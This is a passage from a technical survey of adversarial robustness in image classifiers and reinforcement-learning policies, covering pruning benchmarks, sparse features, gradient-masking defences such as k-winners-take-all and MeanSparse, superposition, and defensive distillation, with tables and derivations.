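| Ye and colleagues | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| Robust Bird | none | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% |
| Flying Bird | none | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

Every method that starts from a dense robust network lost some robustness here, except HYDRA on VGG-16, which gained a point at 90% sparsity. These results are therefore no evidence that pruning protects an adversarially trained network. But the loss can be small. A network with 1% of its weights left can still withstand the attack on 45.5% of test images.

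The dense networks differ by five points before any pruning, which makes the methods harder to rank. HARP starts with the most robust network and finishes well ahead of Ye and colleagues' method at 90% sparsity, but it loses 4.1 points from pruning while theirs loses only 0.7. At 99% sparsity, HARP loses 4.0 points and their method loses 7.2, so HARP's advantage is clearest under extreme pruning. HARP's ordinary accuracy at 99% sparsity was higher than the dense network's (83.11% against 81.30%), which is another reason not to judge a pruned network by ordinary accuracy.

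Training recipes may matter more than refinements to the search. *S2AP*, whose team overlaps with the benchmark's, reports 46.76% for plain HYDRA at 90% sparsity, compared with 43.34% in the benchmark under the same attack and on the same kind of network. This 3.4-point difference is about twice S2AP's largest gain on this network and data set.

Only Flying Bird and HARP kept more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Piras and colleagues suggest that both benefit from adjusting how much to delete from each layer, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' experiments on random deletion. To test this with little computation, Piras and colleagues combined plain magnitude pruning with a simple formula for how much to delete from each layer. Robust accuracy at 99% sparsity rose from 30.04% to 36.98%, higher than several elaborate methods and only slightly below Ye and colleagues'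 method. Few of the original papers had checked whether their selection rule beat magnitude pruning.

Removing whole filters usually reduces robustness more than removing single weights. At 90% sparsity, Ye and colleagues' method fell from 43.68% to 37.30% when it removed filters instead of single weights, and HARP fell from 45.40% to 41.59%. TwinRep, which represents each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, was an exception and still reached 44.30% with 90% of filters removed. Another method, which replaces the final adversarial training with distillation from the dense network, did well at 90% sparsity but fell to 28.95% when it removed 99% of individual weights.

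Several methods had lower robust accuracy in the benchmark than in their original papers. The next table compares the papers' figures under PGD with the benchmark's under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues' published network was slightly sparser than the one in the benchmark, at 93.75% sparsity.

| Method, about 90% deleted | Published, PGD | Benchmark, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 47.00% | 43.68% |
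| Robust Bird | 49.09% | 43.35% |
| Flying Bird | 50.97% | 46.49% |
| TwinRep | 49.30% | 42.93% |

Piras and colleagues call this overestimation. Some of it may instead come from retraining the networks, and they had trouble reproducing two other methods. The attack probably accounts for most of it. When Chen and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack on their own networks, Flying Bird lost 4.1 points at 80% sparsity and the dense network lost 3.7. A stronger attack lowers the figures for both sparse and dense networks, so it changes the comparison between them much less than the figures themselves.

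The ranking also depends on the attack budget. Piras and colleagues used an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to each image, and plotted robust accuracy over a range of budgets. HARP did best at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones, while Flying Bird was best only in a narrow range around 8, the value nearly everyone reports. On ImageNet, a harder task, HARP no longer withstood extreme pruning, and its robust accuracy fell from 23.35% at 90% sparsity to 12.56% at 99%.

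### What "Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness" proves

All these figures come from attacks, and certificates would be stronger evidence of robustness. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied pruning's effect on certified robustness in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, and Pedley and colleagues have since studied it in reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy chooses a series of actions to earn rewards.

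In their threat model the attacker alters what the policy observes at each step, by up to $\varepsilon$, but leaves the actual situation as it is. A robot might misread the angle of its own knee. The theorem covers two kinds of policy, both computed by feedforward networks. A Gaussian policy outputs an average action and adds random noise of fixed spread, and a categorical policy gives probabilities for a list of actions. For either kind, the most reward that the best possible attacker can take away satisfies

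$$\text{loss of reward} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; c\,\tilde{L}\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the kind of policy. The network enters only through $\tilde{L}$, an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. With ReLU units,

$$\tilde{L} = \prod_l \min\Big\{\|W_l\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_l\|_1\,\|W_l\|_\infty}\Big\},$$

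where $\|W_l\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of layer $l$, and $\|W_l\|_1$ and $\|W_l\|_\infty$ are its largest column and row sums of absolute weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these, so pruning can't increase the bound.

The theorem does not rule out an increase in the attacker's actual damage, although the title and abstract say it does. For example, suppose two hidden neurons both copy a positive observation $x$, and the output is 5 times the first minus 5 times the second. The output is always zero, so no attack can change it. Deleting the second output weight makes the output $5x$, which an attacker can change easily, even though $\tilde{L}$ falls from 10 to about 7.1.

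The bound is also likely to be very loose. With a discount of 0.99, a common choice, the factor in front of $c\,\tilde{L}\,\varepsilon$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but no attacker can cause a loss greater than 200 times $R_{\max}$. For a categorical policy ($c = 1/4$) with $\varepsilon = 0.075$, the bound is below this maximum only if $\tilde{L}$ is below about 0.54. A trained network with several layers will normally have a much larger $\tilde{L}$.

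The theorem also assumes that the remaining weights don't change. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that training can enlarge them again. A second theorem adds a term for the reward lost through pruning itself. A pruned policy can therefore receive less reward under attack even if the part of the loss caused by the attacker shrinks.

Their experiments support this. They gradually pruned policies during training on three simulated walking and running tasks, and compared them with dense policies trained to resist the same kind of attack. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, reward under attack rose until about 40% of the weights had been removed. On HalfCheetah, the policy maintained its reward without an attack until about 70% had been removed. On Walker2d, robustness rose at first but collapsed beyond 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. At the best sparsity for each task, the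 reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the dense policy. Pedley and colleagues chose those sparsity levels from the results, so these figures somewhat overstate the benefit. The gains were also smaller and less consistent against an attack that directly lowered the policy's expected reward.

### Hardware faults

When a robust pruned network runs on a cheap chip, its weights can be damaged as well as its inputs. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) simulates one common defect, in which a stored weight becomes stuck at zero. This has the same effect as random pruning without retraining. The network is small, with three convolutional layers, and the task is MNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. After adversarial training, the study deletes the smallest weights, retrains the rest and then sets random remaining weights to zero. The table gives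 averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Weights pruned | PGD, no faults | Unaltered digits, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9% | 70.4 ± 31.1% | 60.5 ± 29.5% |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5% | 80.9 ± 13.8% | 71.1 ± 10.6% |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3% | 93.6 ± 1.4% | 81.1 ± 4.7% |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3% | 89.1 ± 7.0% | 79.0 ± 7.4% |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 17.0% | 54.8 ± 17.8% |

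Without faults, pruning up to 60% of the weights makes no clear difference to accuracy under PGD attack, and pruning 80% lowers it by a point or two. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, the moderately pruned networks look best, but results vary too much across the five runs to rank the networks. Accuracy depends as much on which weights fail as on how many. With 80% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, every network is close to guessing.

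Adversarial training had a clearer effect than pruning. The adversarially trained network lost accuracy on unaltered digits at lower fault rates than an ordinary one, and their accuracies diverged once more than 20% of the weights had failed. The study suggests that faults push the decision boundary back towards the data after adversarial training has moved it away, but it doesn't measure the boundary. It also doesn't simulate weights stuck at one, which could do more harm than missing weights.

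## Sparse activations and sparse features

A classifier can, instead of having sparse weights, have sparse activations, as in Guo and colleagues' penalty experiments, or work from a sparse description of its input. This could help because an adversarial change usually spreads over the whole image, whereas the image often has a compact description. If the classifier keeps only that description, it should discard most of the adversarial change.

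### Keeping only the largest coefficients

Any image is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called a basis. In a wavelet basis, each pattern is a ripple with a certain size and position, and a few large weights, or coefficients, can reproduce most of a natural image. Marzi and colleagues put a filter, which they call a sparsifying front end, before the classifier. It computes the image's coefficients, keeps the $K$ largest, sets the others to zero and turns the result back into pixels. For an MNIST digit with $N = 784$ pixels, keeping 2% leaves about 16 coefficients.

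Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, worked out when an attack cannot change which coefficients the filter keeps. Let $\psi_k$ be the patterns, perpendicular to one another and each of $L_2$ length 1. An $L_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ changes a coefficient by at most $\varepsilon\|\psi_k\|_1$. Suppose the unaltered image has exactly $K$ non-zero coefficients, the smallest of size $\lambda$. The filter keeps the same ones under attack if

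$$\lambda > 2\varepsilon \max_k \|\psi_k\|_1,$$

because the smallest genuine coefficient then stays larger than any that the attack creates. Compact patterns make this easier. A pattern spread evenly over 16 pixels has an $L_1$ norm of 4, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the smallest coefficient only has to exceed 0.8. For a pattern spread over all 784 pixels it would have to exceed 5.6.

When the condition holds, the classifier receives the original image plus the part of the attack that lies along the $K$ kept patterns. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the attack can then lower the score by at most $\varepsilon\|Pw\|_1$ instead of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $Pw$ is the part of $w$ along those patterns. The margin stays the same because the image has no components outside them. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that if the weights are random and the attacker knows the classifier but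 ignores the filter, the damage shrinks to about $K/N$ of its former size, a fiftyfold reduction at 2% sparsity. If the attacker also takes the filter into account, the reduction is smaller by logarithmic factors, and the proof requires compact patterns.

Trained weights are not random, however, because training puts weight on the directions in which images of different classes differ. The filter is designed to preserve exactly those directions. If $w$ lies entirely along the kept patterns, $Pw$ equals $w$ and the filter gives no protection.

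### The front end under stronger attacks

The first tests used a linear SVM that tells "3" from "7". An $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced its accuracy from 98.64% to 0.25%. With the front end, and an attacker who knew about it, accuracy was 95.37%. (Marzi and colleagues had earlier reported 94.62% at a budget of 0.25. A short paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), gives the same figure at a budget of 0.12, so one of the two budgets is probably a misprint.)

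A small change to the input switches few neurons of a ReLU network on or off, so the linear analysis should hold approximately for deep networks too. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a four-layer convolutional network that classifies all ten digits, keeping 3.5% of the coefficients and using an attack budget of 0.2. The "locally linear" attack in the table takes one step in the direction that most raises an incorrect class's score relative to the correct class's.

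| Attack | No front end | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear, one step | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Fast gradient sign, many small steps | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The filter lowers accuracy on unaltered digits by only 0.34 points and raises it greatly under PGD. But the measured robustness falls by 24 points between the first row and the last, so a stronger attack might lower it further. The short paper reported 84.04% even at a larger budget of 0.25, because its attacks took only one step. The adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, so the front end is a much weaker defence than adversarial training.

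The attacks had to account for jumps in the filter's output, which occur when one coefficient replaces another among the $K$ largest. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three methods. One was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the filter as usual but computes the gradient as if the filter returned its input unchanged. BPDA had already defeated several other defences that clean up the image first. Here it left 64.62% accuracy under PGD. The most damaging method, which gave the 61.04%, repeatedly updated its estimate of which coefficients the filter would keep.

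The theory also doesn't explain the failures well. Under the theory, the filter should fail mainly on images where the attack changed which coefficients were kept. But in the experiments, the overlap between the original and new sets of coefficients had almost the same distribution whether the defence failed or succeeded. All these results are for MNIST, where most pixels are black or white and a sparse description is easy to find.

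### A guarantee for sparse codes

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, replaced the fixed basis with a learned dictionary of $p$ patterns and proved a guarantee for the whole classifier. Let $D$ be a matrix whose columns are the patterns, each of length 1. The code for an image $x$ is the solution of a lasso problem,

$$\varphi(x) = \arg\min_z \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

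and a linear classifier then works on the code. The penalty $\lambda$ (no relation to the coefficient size above) makes most entries of the code zero.

The guarantee depends on how close the unused patterns are to entering the code. The residual is the part of the image that the code fails to reproduce. Its correlation with each pattern in use is exactly $\lambda$ in absolute value, and its correlation with each unused pattern is at most $\lambda$. For at least $p - s$ patterns, the correlation falls short of $\lambda$ by the encoder gap $\tau_s$ or more. If the gap is larger than twice the size of the attack, those patterns stay out of the code, and the code changes by at most the attack's size divided by $\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$. The constant $\eta_s$ measures how far any $s$ patterns are from being perpendicular, and is zero if they are perpendicular.

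With margin $\rho$, no $L_2$ change of size $\nu$ can alter the answer if

$$\nu \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\},$$

where $c_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The second term is the familiar margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The first limits the region in which that constant is valid. For example, if $\tau_s = 0.2$, $\eta_s = 0.19$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $c_W = 2$, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.225, so the guarantee covers changes up to 0.1.

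The gap cannot exceed $\lambda$, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond $\lambda/2$, however large the margin. A larger $\lambda$ raises this limit but makes the code cruder and the model less accurate. Sulam and colleagues trained models with 256 patterns on MNIST, with $\lambda$ at 0.2 and 0.3, and tried to certify 200 test digits. They certified a share comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The sparse-coding guarantee is certain and takes little computation, whereas smoothing needs heavy computation and its guarantee can fail with a small probability. In practice $\eta_s$ is too hard to calculate, so the researchers replace it with a larger quantity based on the correlations between patterns, which shortens the certified distance.

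They also bounded the difference between robust error on training images and on new ones. Leaving out logarithms, the bound is the maximum loss times $\sqrt{(d+1)p/m}$, for $m$ training images with $d$ pixels. For their MNIST model and 60,000 images, the square root is about 1.8, so the bound is larger than the maximum loss and guarantees nothing at that size. The certificate for individual images does not depend on this bound.

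### A guarantee for ReLU networks

Silent neurons in a ReLU network play the same role as unused patterns in a sparse code. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, start from a neuron with weights $w_i$, constant term $b_i$ and incoming signal $t$. If $w_i \cdot t + b_i$ is negative, the neuron is silent, and it stays silent under any $L_2$ change to $t$ smaller than

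$$\frac{|w_i \cdot t + b_i|}{\|w_i\|_2}.$$

Suppose a layer has four silent neurons at distances 0.01, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 from switching on. All four are certain to stay silent only for changes up to 0.01. If the analysis treats the first neuron as possibly active, the other three are certain to stay silent for changes up to 0.5. Relying on fewer silent neurons enlarges the region in which the analysis holds.

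Within that region, deleting the safely silent neurons does not change the output. The remaining network has smaller weight matrices, whose norms are at most those of the full matrices. It is still nonlinear, because its neurons can switch on and off. Requiring that no neuron switches would make it linear, but the region could then be tiny, like the 0.01 in the example.

If $r$ is the radius of the region, $\widetilde{W}_k$ are the reduced matrices and $A$ is the output layer, the answer at an input with margin $m$ cannot change as long as

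$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \min\left\{r,\; \frac{m}{2\|A\|_2 \prod_k \|\widetilde{W}_k\|_2}\right\}.$$

To find $r$ for a deep network, one divides each layer's distance by the maximum factor by which the earlier layers can amplify a change. A search then finds the best trade-off between a large region and small matrices for each image. If no silent neurons are deleted, the result is the ordinary guarantee based on a global Lipschitz constant, so the new guarantee is at least as good.

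Muthukumar and Sulam report a Lipschitz constant two to three times smaller than the global one on typical settings. In a small MNIST network, at most half the neurons in each layer were active on any test digit. A two- to threefold reduction helps for a small network, but it would leave AlexNet's bound far too loose to be useful.

In the theorem, robustness depends on how far the silent neurons are from switching on and how much removing them reduces the matrix norms, so the theorem does not prove that sparser activations make a network more robust. A network in which 90% of the neurons are silent but close to the threshold gains almost no robustness.

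### Two defences with unusable gradients

Other researchers enforced sparse activations directly, and two of these defences failed in instructive ways.

In 2018 Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning. Each layer randomly selects some of its neurons, favouring those with large activations, then sets the others to zero and scales up the ones it kept to compensate. The network therefore changes at random between passes, so a gradient computed on one pass may not fit the next. Dhillon and colleagues reported that the pruning improved accuracy under attack. In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over several passes and fixed a numerical fault that had made it explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

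The k-winners-take-all defence of Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020) deterministically keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input can change which activations are kept, so the network's output jumps frequently and its gradient poorly predicts the output even a short distance away. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng claimed a robust accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced this almost to zero by estimating the overall slope of the loss from many random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps.

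Both defences had masked their gradients, and the first attacks failed because they trusted the gradient at a single point on a single pass.

### Flattening small variations

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) starts from a network that has already been adversarially trained. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel's signal over the training set. Before every activation function, it then inserts a step that replaces any value within $\alpha\sigma$ of the mean with the mean and leaves other values alone. If $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1, while 1.15 stays as it is. The result is sparse in that many deviations from the mean are zero. The method requires no retraining, and one pass over CIFAR-10 takes under two minutes.

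The reasoning is that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, yet an attacker can still exploit them. Amini and colleagues applied the method to the leading robust networks of the time, including the record CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
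| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 93.68% | 93.63% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 95.54% | 95.49% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 75.22% | 75.17% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 78.92% | 78.86% | 59.56% | 62.12% |

By their account, all four results ranked first in 2024 under the rules of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks based on AutoAttack.

But replacing a range of values by a constant also makes the gradient zero throughout that range. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, and they ran two further tests on a ResNet-18 to see whether the gain was real. One was AutoAttack's gradient-free random search. The other was an adaptive version of PGD with 50 steps, which penalises changes to the values that the method would flatten, so that the attack works through the values that get past it. These are the results at $\alpha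 = 0.35$, together with those for APGD:

| Attack | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 57.37% | 61.52% | 4.2 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 55.50% | 3.9 |
| Adaptive PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 55.26% | 3.7 |
| APGD | 49.12% | 51.36% | 2.2 |

The gain holds under every attack but is smallest under the strongest one. The adaptive attack is not a demanding test, because it is weaker than APGD, which was not designed with the method in mind. It also does not replace the zero gradients with an approximation, as BPDA does. An attacker would obviously try this next, so the two-point improvements on the leaderboard are best treated as provisional until it is tested.

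The other experiments suggest that the method only improves robustness that a model already has. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the same setting raised accuracy under APGD from 4.86% to 14.52% at a budget of 2, but at a budget of 4 accuracy was close to zero with or without the method. Flattening values around zero, which is closer to the usual meaning of sparse activations, gave somewhat higher robust accuracy than flattening around the mean (52.08% against 51.13% at $\alpha = 0.3$) but reduced accuracy on unaltered images more.

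### Small dense mixtures

All these methods assume that an attacker exploits many small signals at once. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation of where these signals come from. In their theory, each input combines a few features from a long list. Ordinary training gives a neuron a large weight on the feature it should detect, but also tiny weights on many others, which they call a dense mixture.

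Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.03 on each of 10,000 others, with all the features at right angles to one another. An ordinary image might contain 20 of the others, each with strength 1 and a random sign. Together they shift the neuron's input by about 0.13, which is small compared with the shift of 1 from its own feature at the same strength. An attacker who adds 0.005 of each of the 10,000 others changes the image by an $L_2$ length of 0.5 and shifts the neuron's input by 1.5. Random noise of the same length would typically shift it by less than 0.02. If training removed the neuron's weights on the other features, no change of length 0.5 could shift its input by more than 0.5.

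Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in their model, adversarial training removes the dense mixtures. It changes the weights only locally, so each neuron keeps its main feature. The result does not depend on which algorithm finds the adversarial examples, but the theorem concerns simple networks on data built from such features. The evidence for real networks is visual. In a ResNet-34 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, adversarial changes looked like dense noise, while after adversarial training they looked more like parts of real images. This fits the theory but doesn't show that dense mixtures caused the original weakness.

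### Superposition

A related hypothesis attributes adversarial vulnerability to a shortage of neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works when features are rare, because two that overlap seldom occur together. The sparser the features in the data, the more of them a network can represent this way, so under this hypothesis feature sparsity creates the conditions for adversarial vulnerability.

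Three features in a layer of two neurons, for example, can point in directions 120 degrees apart. Reading off the first feature then gives its own strength minus half the strength of each of the others. An attacker who changes the three strengths by an $L_2$ norm of $\varepsilon$ can move the reading by up to $1.22\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ if each feature had its own neuron. More generally, with $n$ features spread evenly over $m$ neurons, the factor for such a linear reading is $\sqrt{n/m}$, so ten times as many features as neurons would make the reading about three times as sensitive.

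Researchers at Anthropic (Elhage and colleagues) linked superposition to adversarial vulnerability in 2022 using toy models, tiny networks that compress a list of known features and reconstruct it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in such a setting, vulnerability to attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length more than triples as superposition forms. It also reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of the number of features per dimension. The survey cautions that the formula for the attack does not alone prove that superposition is the cause.

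In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tried to settle the direction of cause and effect, and argued that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a real network, a ResNet-18, they showed only the second effect. That change in superposition could be a side effect, because adversarial training alters many things about a network. The missing experiment would reduce superposition in a full-sized network by some other means and measure robust accuracy.

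*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a more limited claim, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and does not claim that it is necessary. The evidence comes from toy models and vision transformers. Which features overlap depends on how sparse they are and how they correlate in the data, and the pattern of overlap predicts which attacks work. The paper mostly studies features with known labels. Applying the analysis to a network's middle layers would first require a reliable way to find the features there, and the paper has only preliminary results on that.

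Theory also gives a reason to doubt that superposition is necessary for adversarial fragility. The two-layer networks that Frei and colleagues analysed were fragile even when they had enough neurons for each cluster to have its own, so a shortage of neurons can't have caused their fragility.

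## Defensive distillation, its method and first results

Distillation changes the labels a network learns from but not the network's structure. It began as a way to compress models. A large network, or the average of several, is accurate but takes a lot of computation to run. To reduce that computation, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. Rich Caruana and collaborators had done something similar in 2006, training students to match the teacher's logits.

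### Soft labels and temperature

A training label gives only the correct class. A teacher's probabilities, used as soft labels, also show which wrong classes are more plausible. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but much less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

A good teacher is usually so confident that this information almost disappears. For one handwritten "2", it might put the chance of a "3" at one in a million and the chance of a "7" at one in a billion, while for another "2" the two chances are swapped. The difference reveals something about the shapes of the two digits, but numbers so close to zero hardly affect the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

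$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}.$$

If "2", "3" and "7" were the only classes, these logits would give the probabilities in the example:

| Class | Logit | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 20.7 | 0.999999 | 0.54 |
| "3" | 6.9 | 0.000001 | 0.27 |
| "7" | 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.19 |

At $T = 20$ the student can learn from all three numbers. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so it never changes which label a trained network gives.

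The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and then runs at temperature 1. It can also train on the correct labels alongside the soft labels, in which case the soft-label part of the loss must be multiplied by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$. When $T$ is much larger than the logits, training on soft labels amounts to copying the teacher's logits, apart from a constant added to all of them.

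On MNIST, the teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained on ordinary labels and 74 when trained on the teacher's soft labels at $T = 20$. Another student network never saw a "3" during training, so it could learn about "3"s only from the soft labels of other digits. After the researchers raised its bias for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the "3"s in the test set.

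Soft labels also reduced overfitting. A speech network trained on 3% of the usual data classified 44.5% of test sounds correctly with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft labels. The latter was close to the 58.9% it reached with all the data. However, the teacher had trained on the full data set, so its soft labels carried information from the other 97%.

### From compression to defence

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, made two changes. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, and their aim was to make it harder to fool, not smaller. Defensive distillation works as follows:

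1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training input, still at temperature $T$, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same inputs, at the same temperature, with those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and put it into use.

Defensive distillation trains the network twice but doesn't make the final network slower to run. It needs no adversarial examples, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training and isn't tied to any one attack. Researchers still use it occasionally. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025) trains an image classifier this way, with $T = 100$, for its experiments on adversarial changes.

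### The argument from soft labels

Papernot and colleagues gave two main reasons why this should work, and presented them as a first step for others to build on. One concerns overconfidence:

1. With ordinary labels, the loss on an input of class $t$ is $-\log F_t(x)$. It is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 1, even if the input resembles two classes.
2. With soft labels, the loss is $-\sum_i F_i(x)\log F_i^d(x)$, where $F$ is the teacher and $F^d$ the student. This constrains every output in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. If the teacher gives a badly written "7" a probability of 0.6 of being a "7" and 0.4 of being a "1", the student learns that the two digits look alike.
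3. A student with such labels fits the training inputs less tightly and generalises better around them.
4. A network that generalises better around its training inputs is harder to fool with small changes.

The speech experiment gives the third premise some support, but in defensive distillation the teacher and the student see the same data, so the teacher has no extra examples to pass on. Papernot and colleagues also appealed to a theorem from learning theory, which implies that a training method generalises if it minimises the training error and its result barely depends on any single example. They argued that changing one training example hardly changes the teacher's labels at a suitable temperature, but acknowledged that this doesn't prove that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. Such stability is also easy to obtain, because at a very high temperature a teacher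 gives each of $N$ classes a probability of almost $1/N$, whatever it has learned.

The fourth premise is weaker, since networks with over 99% accuracy on new digits still have adversarial examples close to most of them.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. The soft-label loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so ideal training would produce a copy of the teacher, with the same adversarial examples. Any benefit must come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal. They suggest that soft labels may steer training towards a better solution, but they have no proof of this.

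### The argument from temperature

The other argument concerns the gradients that attackers follow:

1. Attacks use the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. If these are small, an attacker needs a larger change.
2. For fixed logits, the derivatives shrink as the temperature rises.
3. Training at a high temperature therefore produces a network with low sensitivity to its input.
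4. The low sensitivity remains when the temperature returns to 1.

The second premise comes from differentiating the softmax formula. For class $i$ and input feature $x_j$,

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

Papernot and colleagues conclude that a higher $T$ reduces every derivative, because of the factor $1/T$ and because the softmax divides the logits by $T$ before exponentiating them. Their conclusion is true only when $T$ is already large compared with the gaps between the logits. The probabilities $F_i$ and $F_l$ also depend on $T$, and for a confident network they can change far more than the factor $1/T$ does.

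The "2" in the table is a counterexample. Suppose one feature raises the logit for "2" by 1 per unit and leaves the other logits alone. The derivative of $F$, the probability of "2", is then $F(1-F)/T$. It is about 0.000001 at $T = 1$, 0.012 at $T = 20$ and 0.0023 at $T = 100$. Raising the temperature from 1 to 20 makes the derivative about 12,000 times larger, because at $T = 1$ the network gives one class nearly all the probability and its output hardly changes.

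Nor do the logits stay fixed in practice. A network that trains at a higher temperature learns different weights, which can produce larger logits.

Papernot and colleagues called the fourth premise an intuition. They reasoned that returning to temperature 1 changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes, so the low sensitivity must still be "encoded in the weights". They added that "further formal analysis is needed". But at $T = 1$ the factor $1/T$ no longer reduces the derivatives, and an unchanged order of classes doesn't imply that they are small.

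The unchanged order counts against the argument, because a trained student gives the same label at every temperature, so the same inputs fool it at $T = 1$ and at $T = 100$. Resetting the temperature changes only the probabilities and the gradients available to an attacker. If distillation makes adversarial examples rarer or more distant, it must change which class has the highest logit near each input, which the derivation does not cover.

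### Success rates under a saliency-map attack

The case for the defence therefore rested on experiments. Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a wider one on CIFAR-10. Without distillation, the networks were 99.51% and 80.95% accurate, respectively.

The attack came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), an earlier paper by Papernot and others. It changes a few features by a large amount, so its budget is in $L_0$, and it aims for a particular wrong class:

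1. Compute how each input feature affects the output for each class.
2. Find the pair of features that, when increased together, most raises the target class while lowering the total for the other classes. The ranking of features by this rule is called a saliency map.
3. Set both features to a high value, which for a digit means turning two pixels white.
4. Repeat until the network gives the target class or the number of changed features reaches the limit.

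The limit was 112 features, or 14.3% of the pixels of a digit but only 3.6% of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. It came from a test of human perception in the earlier paper. People read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of altered digits when the changes affected fewer than 14.29% of the pixels. With more changes, they read 71% correctly.

For each data set, the researchers picked 100 test images at random and tried to turn each one into each of the nine other classes. The table gives the share of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

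| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, $T = 1$ | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| $T = 2$ | 82.23% | 87.67% |
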